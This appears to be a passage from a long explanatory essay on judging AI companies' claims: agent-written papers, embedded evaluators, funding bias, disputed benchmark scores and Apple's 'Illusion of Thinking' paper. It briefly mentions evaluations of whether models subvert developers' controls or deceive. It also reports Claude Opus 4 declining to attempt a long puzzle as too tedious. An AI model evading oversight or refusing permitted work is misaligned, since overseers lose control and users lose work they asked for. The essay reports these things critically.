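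They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done nearly all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing set-ups. Their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but they dropped them after small, weak tests. They never started over, even though their own review step never recommended acceptance and they had more than half of the $3,000 left. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced a similarly weak paper, though it spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

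Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the team had publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The team discloses this and published the graders' reviews so that readers can check the interpretation.

Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to predict what would happen. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept", so the rejections were not a great surprise. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. These specialists in AI research, evaluation and policy underestimated what a model already on the market could do.

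The experiment doesn't contradict Anthropic's index. Much of the work at a frontier developer may consist of improving a known score, which agents do well, while people decide which scores are worth improving. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. Anthropic's research managers probably have a good idea, and their estimate would be more useful to outsiders than another figure for lines of code.

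### What outsiders see better

A developer's usage data cover only its own products. Anthropic (2026) studies how people use Claude through its website and how businesses use it in their own software. Such records might show that a hospital drafts letters with Claude, but not that its doctors rewrite most of them. They also wouldn't show that a neighbouring hospital tried a rival product and gave up. An economist who surveys hospitals can find out both. Narayanan and colleagues argue that we have even less reason to trust industry leaders about AI's effects on society than about the technology, because products lag years behind what models can do and customers take longer still to adopt them.

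Outsiders are also better placed to compare companies. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one public score per model. Anthropic has built its own version of this index from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. An Anthropic engineer who wants to know whether OpenAI is ahead probably has to use the same public scores as everyone else.

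### What insiders can't tell the public

Much of what company researchers know never appears in their public statements. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information relevant to safety would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Employees who have promised confidentiality can't disclose such information.

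Suppose a scientist has watched an unreleased model finish a month-long project. She can't mention this in an interview, so she says only that she expects rapid progress. A colleague who has seen nothing unusual but believes in the company might say the same. If 90% of company scientists would say it after seeing such a result, and 60% would say it without seeing one, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. Her listeners can't tell what evidence she has, however good it is. They also can't learn much from an insider who declines to comment, because confidentiality rules cover disappointing models too.

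### Evaluators inside the companies

Independent evaluators could examine the evidence inside a company and publish a judgment. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give them access similar to its own employees', and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

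Anthropic announced its first arrangements on 15 October and OpenAI on 16 November. The terms below come from the evaluators and from reports by ITPro and Reuters, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with company computers and office space. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
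| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Six people for four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
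| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish |

METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data and model architecture. OpenAI's arrangements are further from what Altman promised. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem free to talk to employees at all. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that also bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless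 OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Most of these evaluators will add little to the debate about how fast AI is improving, because OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's pace is directly relevant to that debate. Readers still have to take the result on trust, but they are now trusting METR as well as the company, which is an improvement if the evaluator is independent. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who own shares in the company they assess, but the companies still choose their evaluators.

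Evaluators also need enough time. Two METR staff members and a third researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or overconfident.

Checking Anthropic's index would be easier. METR could draw 200 pieces of work at random and have people grade them without seeing the grades that Anthropic's models gave. If the graders also put 26% at AL4, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, small enough to rule out a true figure of 15%.

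## Do employers and funders bend what is published?

Outsiders learn what company researchers know mainly from papers, reports and announcements, and the companies that pay for these care how they turn out. So do funders of professors and nonprofits. A funder can influence research without anyone faking data, because the published papers can all be accurate and still give a false picture if others are missing.

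### Four routes of distortion

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) reports that a sponsor can influence a trial at many points, from the framing of the question to the "spin" in the conclusions. Most of these influences take one of four routes, illustrated here with an invented company that sells a coding assistant.

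| Route | What the company does | What readers don't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Measures how fast programmers finish, but not how many bugs they leave | Whether the code is any good |
| Choice of method | Tests the assistant on small new projects, against having no AI tool at all | How it does on old code, or against a rival |
| Selective publication | Runs three studies and publishes the one that found a benefit | The other two results |
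| Wording of conclusions | Describes a 3% gain that could be chance as "faster development" | How weak the evidence is |

Even if every number a company publishes is correct, it may not have submitted some of its studies or investigated some questions. Peer reviewers can object to a paper's method or wording, but they can't see these omissions.

The tobacco industry is the most extreme example of a funder influencing what is published by choosing which questions to study. As Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) recount in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, American cigarette makers set up a research council in the 1950s, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. By 1986 the council claimed to have spent more than $130 million on research that led to nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this research was sound, but most of the money went to subjects other than tobacco's effects on health. When the council did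 fund research into what causes lung cancer, it looked for causes other than smoking, such as pet birds. Someone who read only those papers could have found most of them convincing and still learned little about whether smoking is dangerous.

Selective publication makes even a sound study less informative. Suppose a study of the coding assistant has an 80% chance of finding a benefit if the assistant helps, and a 30% chance if it doesn't, because the measurements are noisy. If the company runs one study and publishes it whatever the result, a favourable finding has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7. If it runs three and publishes a single favourable one, the ratio is

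(1 − 0.2³) / (1 − 0.7³) = 0.992 / 0.657 ≈ 1.5.

The published paper could be identical in both cases, so readers can't work out its value from the paper alone. They would need to know how many studies the company ran.

### What medicine has measured

The best measurement of sponsorship's effect is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

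| Sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means sponsored studies were 27% more likely to have favourable results. If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a treatment, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often (a ratio of 0.83), which is evidence of distortion through wording. The estimate for harms comes from only four papers and is too uncertain to show a difference in either direction.

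Lundh and colleagues checked for standard sources of bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. They found sponsored studies no worse than others on any of them and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. A reader who checked the methods for these flaws would therefore not have found the cause of the gap.

Part of this pattern could be harmless. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 279 of 303 trials paid for only by industry (92%) favoured the sponsor's product. As with Goldman's cancer-drug figures, companies may have paid mostly for trials of their most promising products, and doctors probably cite successful trials more than failures. But a 2003 review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, attributed much of the bias to unpublished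 results and badly chosen comparators, the treatments against which companies test their products.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, separated these causes by comparing trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than its main rival, Eli Lilly's Prozac, in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across all the antidepressants and antipsychotics in the study, a drug seemed 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial than when the maker wasn't involved.

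Most of that gap came from selective publication. The gap shrank considerably when Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data, while differences in dose, trial length and patients explained little. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, which makes a trial harder to hide.

For AI, the medical evidence mostly shows how funding can distort what is published. A company that pays for tests can choose which ones to run and which to publish, and readers can't detect this by checking each paper for mistakes. But there is no reason to think that company-funded AI papers are also 27% more likely to be favourable. Medical researchers can estimate such a number because most trials declare their funding and many measure similar outcomes. AI papers vary much more, and some don't test a product.

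The bias in AI could be larger or smaller than in drug research. AI companies have no general duty to register a test before running it, so they can leave bad results unpublished more easily than drug companies can. But outsiders can often repeat a test on a released model within days, whereas a late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average. A drug company's incentives are also clearer. It gains if its drug looks effective, while a frontier developer may want investors to think AI will soon do most jobs and legislators to think it won't cause job losses.

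### Company money in AI research

Studies of company funding in AI have mostly measured who gets the money, what the recipients study and how often others cite them. They haven't compared funded and independent tests of the same product the way Oostrom did.

Abdalla and Abdalla looked up research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 they could classify, 77 (52%) had received grants or awards from a large technology company at some point in their career. They found no funding information for the other 118, so the true share for all 267 could be anywhere from 29%, if none of the 118 had company money, to 73%, if all of them did.

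Their most quoted figure is that 58% of the professors who had published on AI ethics had company funding, again counting only those with known funding sources. The share was the same among all professors working on AI, so this isn't evidence that companies were singling out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't show that companies intend to influence research. They argue that funding can influence it even without that intent, because professors who need grants will lean towards projects that funders like.

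*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) covered a much larger set of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% of those with company funding became highly cited, compared with 4% of those with public or nonprofit funding and 2% of those that acknowledged no funding. Company-funded papers also cited one another slightly more than expected.

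This could mean that companies have too much influence over what the field reads, or that they pay for the best work. We can't tell which from citations, and Gnewuch and colleagues didn't test whether the findings favoured the funders. They also identified funding from acknowledgements. Google employees may not list their salaries there, so the study probably counts some papers that companies paid for entirely as unfunded.

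There is more evidence about which questions researchers choose to study. Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared papers from five AI companies and six American universities in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They argue that companies concentrate on testing and adjusting models before release and neglect what happens when people use them. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as medical uses, persuasion and misinformation, and research on bias had become almost entirely the work of academics.

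Commercial interests may explain this neglect, because a study showing that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice could be used in a lawsuit. But only 6% of the academic papers covered those high-stakes subjects, so most of the neglect has some other cause. Professors may lack data about how people use the products, as Strauss and colleagues suggest, or may find these subjects less interesting. Companies also devoted 18% of their generative-AI papers to safety and reliability in general, compared with 13% for the universities.

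A university affiliation doesn't rule out company influence either. Academics who study social media also depend on companies for data. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) covers 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, received money from or collaborated with Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. The definition is broad, since one joint paper with a Google employee on another subject would count, but the journals' rules called for disclosing these ties.

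Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that company ties were more common in research on why users share misinformation than in research on how the platforms work. Companies might prefer studies that blame users. Researchers who want to run experiments on users might also need a company's help more. The study can't separate these explanations.

### Disputes at Google and OpenAI

Comparing a draft with the published paper sometimes reveals a company's influence directly. Reuters did this at Google for an investigation that appeared in Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). That year Google had introduced an extra review for papers on subjects such as bias in its own services, self-driving vehicles, China and the oil industry. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively.

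One of the papers was about systems that recommend content, like YouTube's. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but also not to hide the real challenges. In a draft, the authors mentioned YouTube and warned that such systems could promote disinformation and political polarisation. The published version did not mention any Google products, and in it the authors wrote that the systems could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". Someone who read only that version would not have known that its authors had been more worried.

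Another paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a *Harry Potter* novel. After more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers, the authors removed a passage saying that such output could infringe copyright or break European privacy law, but they still published the technical finding. Readers could still learn what the models could do, but they lost important information about whether Google had a legal problem.

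Google declined to comment on the investigation. Its head of AI, Jeff Dean, said that month that Google supported research on AI ethics and was improving its review process. He also said Google had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year, among over 1,000 projects. The three cases don't show how common such interference was. Reuters may have missed others, and researchers who expect trouble may avoid a subject, leaving no draft to compare.

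The dispute at OpenAI, which *WIRED* reported in December 2025, was about economics. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), the researcher Tom Cunningham left that September after telling colleagues that his team was becoming OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Anonymous sources said OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish findings about harms such as job losses and preferred favorable ones, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

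OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic research, which also covered where disruption might occur. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that he wasn't against discussing hard subjects, but that OpenAI was "not just a research institution" and had to take responsibility for outcomes. Kwon's reply is compatible with Cunningham's complaint, because a company could suppress a finding for that reason. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that OpenAI's chief economist reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who is known for managing political crises. This raises concern about the team's independence, but doesn't prove that Lehane interfered.

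The case against OpenAI is weaker than the one against Google because neither account identifies a particular finding that OpenAI held back. Cunningham's testimony deserves some weight, since he saw the process and gave up his job over it. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, also said when he left in 2024 that it had become hard to publish on everything he considered important. But people who resign in frustration are not a random sample of a company's researchers.

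Papers can also be missing for reasons other than suppression. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that companies may keep safety research private so that rivals can't use it, or because nobody wants to write a paper. The effect on a reader's view of AI progress depends on which research is missing. Unpublished studies of job losses would make AI look less disruptive than it is, unpublished training methods would make it look less advanced, and unpublished failures would make it look more advanced.

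### Three disputed test scores

Outsiders can check a company's claims more easily when they can test the model themselves. Three well-known models have had two very different results on the same benchmark.

| Model and test | Higher result | Lower result | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath | About 25%, announced by OpenAI | About 10%, measured by Epoch AI | Different setup and model version |
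| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena | 2nd place, announced by Meta | 32nd place for the released model | Meta submitted a special version |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9%, measured by ARC Prize | 62.7%, measured by ARC Prize | Different software around the same model |

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it said the model solved about a quarter of FrontierMath's problems when given a lot of computing power. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%. OpenAI probably used a set of 180 problems and Epoch a set of 290, in which case the difference of 15 percentage points is about four standard errors, too large to be explained by chance.

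Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems. ARC Prize, which had tested the o3 model that OpenAI showed in December, said the released o3 was a different model. Both scores could therefore be correct. The higher score was better evidence of what OpenAI's technology could do at great expense, while the lower score was better evidence of what a customer would get.

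Selection played a larger part in Meta's case. LMArena ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. In April 2025 Meta advertised second place for Llama 4 Maverick. LMArena had counted the votes correctly, but Meta had submitted an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, which the public couldn't use and which Meta mentioned only in small print. The version that people could download came 32nd.

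Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had also tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the release. Choosing the highest-scoring of many variants inflates the reported score, even if all of them are equally good. If luck typically moves a variant's score by 10 points, the best of 27 identical variants will score about 20 points too high on average. Publishing one favourable drug trial out of several creates the same problem. Testing many variants could have given Meta an advantage over a company that tested only one, though it can't explain a drop of 30 places.

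In September 2026 ARC Prize reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules it must discover. The scores differed by harness, the software that shows the model the environment and carries out its actions. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own context management, which selects the parts of a long history that stay in the model's input. ARC Prize measured both scores, so the gap is not between a company's claim and an independent test.

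OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the test, leaving almost nothing to improve, but that is true only with OpenAI's software. ARC Prize compares models using the standard harness, which is the better way to judge whether Astra beats a competitor. The 99.9% that Astra scored with OpenAI's software matters more for the claim that AI can't solve such environments, because that claim is about what is possible. The result is real, although it doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to the model.

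In all three cases, the company publicised the result from the setup that favoured its model. It therefore makes sense to treat a company's score as close to the best it could get, and to ask which model and setup produced it. The gaps give little reason to dismiss the scores themselves, because none seems to have come from a mistake in measurement.

### Professors, donors and audiences

FrontierMath shows why independent organisations need the same scrutiny. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but Epoch disclosed this only when OpenAI announced o3. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and admitted that it should have been more open. The secrecy was a good reason to distrust the 25% OpenAI reported for o3 until somebody else had tested the model. But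 Epoch then published a score less than half that, which is evidence that the funding hadn't biased its result in OpenAI's favour.

The boundary between companies and universities is just as blurred in economics. OpenAI employs professors part-time as economists in residence, including Annie Liang of Northwestern University. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns part of OpenAI, expects to spend at least $1 billion within a year on causes that include jobs and economic impact, according to its job advertisement *Head of Econ Lab*. An economist studying whether AI destroys jobs could therefore have a grant from an institution that profits from selling AI. Her work might be excellent, but readers couldn't tell from her university's name alone who funded it.

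Companies use this argument against their critics too. Abdalla and Abdalla note that Google questioned the work of a nonprofit, the Campaign for Accountability, because the software company Oracle funded it and had an interest in hurting Google. Google had a point, though the same reasoning applies to research that Google funds. Abdalla and Abdalla leave Oracle off their list of large technology companies, so their figures would not include a professor's grant from Oracle as company money.

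Foundations also choose which research to fund. Strauss and colleagues received money from three, including the Omidyar Network. One of the team, Tim O'Reilly, founded a publishing company, and the paper lists copyright among the subjects that AI companies neglect. It also recommends giving outside researchers more data, which would help researchers like them. These interests don't make the paper's counts wrong, and anyone can check the counts. But a team with other interests might have picked a different list of neglected subjects.

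Nonprofits that warn about dangerous AI may attract more donations when AI seems to be advancing quickly. If this incentive determined what METR published, it would probably not have publicised its trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. A long record of such inconvenient results would be good evidence that an organisation is unbiased, though a single one doesn't prove it. Universities can be tested in the same way. A professor known for a theory of what neural networks can't do has a reputation to lose if the theory is wrong, so a result she publishes against it carries more weight.

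Critics with large audiences can distort the record by all four routes without any company money. Suppose someone writes a newsletter for readers who enjoy seeing AI fail. He asks the free version of a chatbot 40 questions, once each, and posts only the three it got wrong. He writes that AI "can't" do arithmetic, when he has only seen that it sometimes doesn't. His screenshots are authentic, but a company could post three authentic successes from the same 40 questions, and in both cases a reader needs to see the other 37 answers.

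### Warnings from employees

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about the speed of AI development. Letters like this seem especially credible because they look like statements against interest, claims that harm the people who make them. People rarely accept such harm for something they don't believe. Many of the employees own shares that could lose value if their companies slowed down, and a junior researcher who criticises her employer's plans may damage her career.

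Kersting offers the other reading, that warnings help the companies by serving as a sales pitch. Strict rules could also hurt small competitors more than large companies with many lawyers, and if everyone slowed down together, the leaders would keep their lead and save money. David Sacks, as the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", eWeek reports. Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

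There is evidence against a simple version of this theory. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the main backers of a political fund that regards most AI safety regulation as an obstacle. If alarm about AI reliably brought rules that suited the leading companies, he would have less reason to pay for opposition to such rules. But Anthropic, which markets itself as the careful developer, might gain from rules that OpenAI would rather avoid.

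Employees' interests also differ from their employer's. An engineer gains little, except through her shares, if a rule shuts out a small competitor, and she alone bears the risk of annoying her manager by signing a letter. That makes the cynical reading less plausible for a letter by staff than for an essay by a chief executive. It becomes more plausible if the company encouraged the letter, because signing then carries no risk and may even help a career.

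What the writers ask for can help distinguish the two readings. A demand that would bind their own employer even if competitors carried on involves a real sacrifice, whereas a call for a slowdown that starts only when everyone agrees involves none until then. Anthropic's call in June for companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown was of the second kind. The company gave up more when it promised in September, before OpenAI did, to let evaluators inside.

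Even when people have something to lose by signing a warning, their signatures are mainly evidence that they are sincere. They may have seen worrying results in unreleased models, or they may have already believed that AI was dangerous and taken the job for that reason. If 200 people sign at companies with 10,000 employees, readers also need to know why the other 9,800 didn't. They may disagree, be afraid to sign or never have seen the letter. A warning would be much stronger evidence that its claims are true if it described a specific test result that an evaluator inside the company could confirm.

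## Did it matter that "The Illusion of Thinking" came from Apple?

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reported in June 2025 that several leading AI models failed completely at simple puzzles once the puzzles got long enough. Apple had no leading AI model, and in the public argument that followed, some readers dismissed the paper as a slow competitor's excuse, while others believed it because it came from Apple. But other researchers could easily repeat the tests, and soon did.

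### What Apple's researchers tested

"The Illusion of Thinking" tests reasoning models, which companies usually promote with scores on mathematics tests. But a model may have seen the questions during training. Shojaee and colleagues noticed a possible sign of this in results from AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 edition than on the 2024 edition, but the models did worse. The team therefore switched to four puzzles that it could make harder one step at a time, and wrote programs to check every move.

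| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, without moving backwards | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
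| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to n |

"The Illusion of Thinking" mainly compared models with and without reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run either way, and the Chinese company DeepSeek offers a reasoning model, R1, and an ordinary one, V3. Some tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. The models had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could not run code or use other tools. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments).

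On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to about zero.

"The Illusion of Thinking" found that reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but wrote less near the point where they began to fail, even though most had plenty of their token budget left. The drop was clearest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. When the prompt included a method for solving Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at about the same number of disks. This surprised the researchers, because following a method should be easier than inventing one.

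The number of moves a puzzle required did not predict its difficulty for the models. Claude almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has fewer worked examples of River Crossing for models to learn from.

### Why the answers get so long

To move the largest of n disks, a player must first move the other n − 1 disks to the spare peg. She then moves the largest disk once and puts the others back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then

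M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1.

One disk takes one move, and each extra disk doubles the total and adds one, so two disks take 3 moves, three take 7 and four take 15. Each total is one less than a power of two, since 2(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1.

Each extra disk therefore roughly doubles the length of the solution, although choosing each move gets no harder for someone who knows the method. Apple's researchers asked for a complete list of moves and marked an answer wrong if any move was illegal. A correct list has 255 moves for eight disks and 32,767 for fifteen.

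### Apple's motives and Apple's name

The paper appeared just before Apple's annual developer conference, while the company lagged behind OpenAI and Google in generative AI. VentureBeat quoted a critic who suspected Apple of trying to lower expectations. In TechTarget's *Apple AI paper likely self-serving but has some merit*, David Nicholson of the Futurum Group, a research firm, said the motivation for the discussion was "purely in Apple's interest", but he also thought the paper had a point.

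Others treated Apple's name as a credential. According to VentureBeat, Ruben Hassid, who created a tool for writing LinkedIn posts, wrote that "Apple just proved" that reasoning models don't reason at all. Tangermann wrote in *Apple Researchers Just Released a Damning Paper* that "Apple's own top minds" were questioning the models. Michael Bennett of the University of Illinois Chicago told TechTarget that a paper from "a major force in the industry" was worth remembering, though he didn't accept it uncritically.

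The theory about the conference is not very convincing. Marcus points out in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* that many of the same researchers had published a similar critique a year earlier, so they probably didn't take up the subject to help with an event in June 2025. Apple was also promising its customers AI features, and might not have welcomed bad publicity for the technology.

Even if Apple published "The Illusion of Thinking" to embarrass its competitors, neither that motive nor Apple's success as a company shows whether Claude can solve Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. Anyone could test that by giving Claude the puzzle and counting its mistakes. A motive could have affected which puzzles the team chose or how boldly it worded its conclusions, as the evidence on industry funding suggests. That is a good reason to try other puzzles and read the conclusions carefully, but not to assume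 that the measurements are wrong.

Some critics pointed out that the first author, Parshin Shojaee, was an intern. Marcus answered in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that four of the six authors had PhDs, and that the quality of the work was what mattered anyway. He was right that quality is what matters, and Apple's reputation doesn't change that.

### Puzzles with no solution

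The most serious mistake was in River Crossing. No sequence of moves can get six or more pairs across in a boat with three seats. The June version of the study included such puzzles and counted the models' answers as failures. The team has since removed every River Crossing puzzle with more than five pairs, but says its main finding stands because most of the models already failed the three-pair puzzle, which is solvable.

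The longest Tower of Hanoi puzzles had a similar problem. Lawsen (2025) estimates in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that a model needs about ten tokens to write one move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Fits within 64,000 tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | Yes |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
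| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

Models with this token limit could not have given a complete answer for 13 disks, however well they understood the puzzle. Apple's researchers later removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the models had started to fail at seven or eight disks, where the answer takes up at most 4% of the limit. Marcus made this point in the paper's defence, and it is a good one, because the token limit doesn't explain those earlier failures.

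### Did the models make mistakes or give up?

Even a small error rate makes a long answer likely to fail. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve the 31-move, five-disk Tower of Hanoi in 73% of attempts (0.99³¹) and the 255-move, eight-disk version in only 8% (0.99²⁵⁵). Accuracy could therefore fall to nearly zero as disks are added, without any sudden loss of ability.

Random mistakes at a steady rate don't explain why Claude did so much worse with eight disks than with seven, though. An eight-disk solution consists of two seven-disk solutions with one move between them. According to Marcus, Claude solved seven disks less than 80% of the time and eight disks almost never. If it solved seven 75% of the time, a steady error rate would have it solve eight about 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75). The models' first mistake with eight disks also typically came around move 40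 or 50, although Claude often made 127 correct moves in a row with seven.

Apple's researchers concluded that the models don't apply a method consistently. Lawrence Chan, of METR, found another explanation when he repeated part of the experiment for *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working through them. The newer Claude Opus 4 often refused to try, and called the ten-disk puzzle "extremely tedious and error prone".

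Chan's result would explain why the models wrote less near the point of failure. In *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, Dubach (2025) quotes a related argument by Sean Goedecke. Goedecke argues that a puzzle with eight disks tests whether a model can work through an algorithm, while one with ten tests whether it can find a way to avoid doing so. Plotting both on one curve makes a change of approach look like a loss of ability. But Chan described this behaviour only for nine disks or more, so it may not explain the failures with eight.

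Chan's rerun also suggests that giving the models the algorithm didn't help because Claude already knew it. Apple's researchers answered this objection by repeating the test with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less famous, and again the algorithm didn't help. But the Checker Jumping algorithm is a search procedure that tries one move after another and backs up at dead ends. A model following it would still have to search for the solution, so this test doesn't isolate the ability to carry out known steps.

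### Answers written as code

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials. A model that can write this program has some access to the method, though it may only have memorised the program, which appears on many websites and in many textbooks.

Apple's researchers didn't allow code because they wanted to test reasoning without help. They compare the puzzles to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, even though software would give the answer at once. The ban makes sense for testing how well the model can carry out steps by itself, but it is artificial for judging what an AI product can do for an engineer, because many products let the model run code. Chan adds that he would write a script too, since he could hardly write out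 1,023 moves without a mistake.

Marcus admits that many people fail with eight disks, but says we should expect more of machines because we built computers to do tedious work without errors. That is a fair demand if we want to rely on a model. But errors don't show that a model isn't reasoning unless they also show that people aren't. Apple's researchers didn't test people on the puzzles, so their study can't show whether people's accuracy would drop in the same way.

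### A rebuttal that began as a joke

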